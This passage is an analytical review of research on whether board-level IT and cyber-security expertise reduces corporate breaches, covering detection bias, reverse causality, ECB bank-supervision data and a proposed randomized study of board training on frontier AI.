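The same three researchers had earlier found something different in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (2017), which studied S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2013. Companies with an IT-expert chief executive, or with a technology committee on the board, were more likely to detect and report breaches, while those with an IT-expert finance director were less likely to report one. The researchers attributed the first result to better detection and the second to better prevention. Both readings are plausible, but no result could count against expertise if more breaches and fewer breaches both count in its favour.

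*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that firms with technology committees reported more breaches, though the link weakened as the committees grew older. New committees may have uncovered intrusions that had gone unnoticed for years, or firms may have created committees when they were already in trouble. After an outside attack, share prices fell less at firms with a committee. Investors seem to have found the committees reassuring, but that doesn't show that the committees made firms safer.

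Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied chief executives who had worked in IT and boards that shared directors with technology companies, using Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Both reduced the likelihood of a breach in larger firms compared with smaller ones, and each strengthened the effect of the other. Even the smaller firms were among America's largest, so the result is of little use for judging a payment company with 40 employees. Sitting on a technology company's board is also weak evidence that a director understands security.

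The study closest to the question is *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an unsigned conference manuscript covering 3,811 American listed companies from 2010 to 2021. It measures expertise as the share of directors with an IT-related degree. Companies with more of these directors did not have significantly fewer breaches overall, or fewer malware attacks. They did have fewer phishing attacks, attacks through wrongly configured systems and cases of unauthorised access, and they lost fewer records when breached. They also wrote more about cyber security in annual reports but did not appear to spend more on IT, so the manuscript suggests that IT-educated directors improve a company's security culture.

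Those findings may rest on very few cases. The manuscript puts the average share of IT-educated directors at 0.1%. On boards of about nine people, that would mean roughly 200 boards with such a director among the study's 22,106 annual records. Phishing attacks appear in 0.3% of all the records, so a researcher would expect fewer than one among those 200 even if the directors made no difference. A complete absence of phishing at their companies would therefore prove little. (The manuscript also gives an average of 0.9% for both finance and services, which is hard to reconcile with 0.1% overall, so there may have been more of these boards.)

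### How a safer firm can look worse

Researchers can count only the breaches that firms discover and disclose. Suppose 1,000 firms have an expert director and 1,000 do not, and the experts persuade their firms to pay for better defences and monitoring.

| | No expert on the board | Expert on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms that intruders break into in a year | 60 | 40 |
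| Share of those that discover and report it | 30% | 75% |
| Reported breaches | 18 | 30 |
| Breaches that nobody reports | 42 | 10 |

In this invented example, experts cut the actual number of breaches by a third. But a researcher working from public reports would count 30 breaches at firms with experts and 18 at firms without them, and conclude that firms with experts suffer two-thirds more.

An expert director could also make a firm look safer than it is by helping it argue that a minor breach did not need disclosing. Researchers therefore need an independent measure of how many intrusions each firm detects, and public records do not contain one.

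### Experts who arrive after the attack

Firms also tend to improve their governance after something goes wrong. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* found that companies added IT-educated directors in the three years after a breach. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which questions many of the same organisations each year, found that those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve on all five basic controls in the government's Cyber Essentials scheme. Organisations with only minor incidents showed no clear change.

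If companies add experts to their boards after a breach, a study of a single year could find experts mainly at breached companies, making them look useless or even harmful. Researchers try to avoid this by comparing a board's expertise in one year with breaches in later years. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* used this method and found that companies that had added IT-educated directors later had fewer breaches. But a breached company usually replaces software, passwords and staff as well as changing its board, so the new director may account for little of the improvement. A company would also probably do better after an unusually bad year even if it changed nothing.

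Reported breaches are rare, which makes modest effects hard to find. Suppose 2% of firms report a breach each year and an expert director reduces this to 1.5%. A researcher would need about 10,800 annual records from firms with an expert director, and as many from firms without one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A study with a few hundred expert directors could easily miss a real benefit, and any large benefit it did report could well be due to chance.

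### What banks told the ECB

Supervisors have better data than the public because banks must tell them about attacks they would rather not publicise. In the ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the 2020 SREP IT Risk Questionnaire* (2021), 40% of large euro-area banks reported at least one successful attack in 2019. If expert directors cut that share to 30%, detecting the difference would take about 350 annual records from banks with such directors and 350 from banks without them. Around 110 banks could supply these in less than seven years if half of them had expert directors.

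The ECB found that in 2019, the 30 banks with at least three IT experts on their boards spent 8.7% of their IT budgets on security, compared with 4.3% at the other banks it looked at. They said they detected attacks in three hours on average, compared with 14 hours at the others.

The previous year's figures, in the ECB's *Annual report on the outcome of the SREP IT Risk Questionnaire*, also linked having more IT experts with fewer successful attacks and less downtime. The differences listed for 2019 did not include fewer attacks.

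These are simple comparisons of what banks said about themselves, and other differences between the banks could explain them. The 30 banks also spent a larger share of their outsourcing budgets on cloud services (17% against 6%). A bank with a digital strategy might recruit technologists to its board and also have newer systems that are easier to monitor. A bank's average detection time also leaves out the stealthiest intruders if the bank never notices them.

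The banks with more experts also judged their own risks and controls more harshly, which suggests that their boards had a more realistic picture of their weaknesses. A supervisor who trusts self-assessments could therefore mistake the better-informed bank for the riskier one. Both reports compared banks with three or more experts to banks with fewer, so neither tests the ECB's later policy of wanting at least one specialist non-executive.

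### "Savvy" boards and profits

The claim that companies with "AI-savvy" boards do better comes from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. *Digitally Savvy Boards* (Woerner, 2025) summarises the centre's work. In 2019 the centre searched directors' biographies for 275 words and phrases that it took as signs of digital knowledge. Companies with at least three "digitally savvy" directors outperformed others in their industry by about 30% on several financial measures. Those with one or two did no better than those with none, and one chair recalled that when the board had two such directors, "they talked mostly to each other".

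When the centre repeated the search in 2024, the share of boards that qualified had risen from 24% to 72%, and the link with financial performance had disappeared. The researchers then made a new word list that gave more weight to AI and other recent technologies. By that measure, 26% of boards qualified. Their companies' return on equity averaged 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below.

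None of this research is about security. A company that adopts AI quickly may earn more and also give attackers more targets. Profitable companies can also attract sought-after directors, so the profits may have come first. Because the researchers changed the list after the old one had stopped predicting performance, the new result needs testing on data from later years. The research does show that a marker of expertise can quickly lose its meaning, since a biography that set a director apart in 2019 was ordinary five years later.

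### Does training change decisions?

No published study appears to compare the decisions of trained and untrained boards on cyber risk. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* recommends training for directors, but it examined their degrees, which most of them earned decades ago. The UK government's survey recorded how often boards trained and found a weaker tendency for training to increase over time, even though the boards of large businesses were discussing cyber security more often.

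Lowry and colleagues give some reasons to doubt the usual training for directors. Directors often learn from the head of security, whose work they are meant to judge, or from professional bodies that supply lists of questions. A director can ask a good question from a list without being able to judge the answer. Proudfoot and Madnick add that training goes out of date quickly. One director they interviewed, the technology specialist on several boards, admitted struggling to keep up with AI and cyber security.

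Exercises may work better because they reveal a specific problem that the board can fix. Mark Rigotti, who heads the Australian Institute of Company Directors, took part in three simulated attacks in a year. Garaca Djurdjevic reports that he learned that too many people in the room can slow the response, and that unclear delegations can leave managers waiting for decisions. If a board rewrites its delegations after such an exercise, an outsider can check the change. But this is one person's experience, and nobody has shown that boards that hold more exercises recover faster from real attacks.

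### A study that could measure the value of understanding frontier AI

The breach studies use data that end in 2021 or earlier, and the ECB's comparisons cover 2018 and 2019. Li and colleagues published in June 2026, but their data end in 2018. Proudfoot and Madnick's article came out five days before Anthropic announced Mythos. Data from before 2026 cannot show how much a board's understanding of frontier AI helps. Knowledge that helped a board reduce phishing in 2015 may not help it decide how much testing to give up for faster patches.

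A supervisor could find out more by offering training to boards in random order. Suppose 100 banks agree to take part. Half of the boards, chosen by lot, receive training on frontier AI in January and the other half in July. In June, before the second group starts, the researchers compare the two groups in three ways:

- **Understanding:** each board discusses the same short case, such as a patching report that leaves out the flaws with extensions. Two assessors who do not know which boards have had training score the discussion.
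- **Decisions:** the researchers record whether the board has changed a repair limit, refused an extension or moved money since January.
- **Exposure:** outside testers measure how long critical flaws stay open, then run the same simulated attack on every bank with a current frontier model and time how long the bank takes to notice.

Because the testers launch the attacks themselves, they know how many there were, so a bank cannot look worse for detecting more of them. Researchers would also not have to wait for rare breaches. If banks took 30 days on average to repair a critical flaw and typically differed from that average by about 12 days, 100 banks would give a better than 80% chance of detecting a seven-day improvement.

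The design has weaknesses. Banks share consultants, so boards waiting for training might learn much of the material from them early, which would make the training look less useful than it is. Five months is also too short to hire engineers or replace an old system. And banks that know they are in a study may speed up patching while it runs, so the testers would need to test again a year later.

This study would measure the value of training, not of an expert director, because a supervisor cannot assign directors to banks at random. To measure the effect of an expert director, researchers could look at banks whose only specialist left because a fixed term had ended, since the timing of such a departure has little to do with the bank's cyber risk. If repairs then slowed relative to similar banks that kept their specialist, that would be fairly good evidence that the specialist had made a difference.

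The ECB said in 2024 that it would assess how its new policy affected boards' collective knowledge. To learn whether the banks also became safer, it would have to compare changes in each board's membership with the bank's later inspection findings and repair times, and it already holds many of the records it would need.
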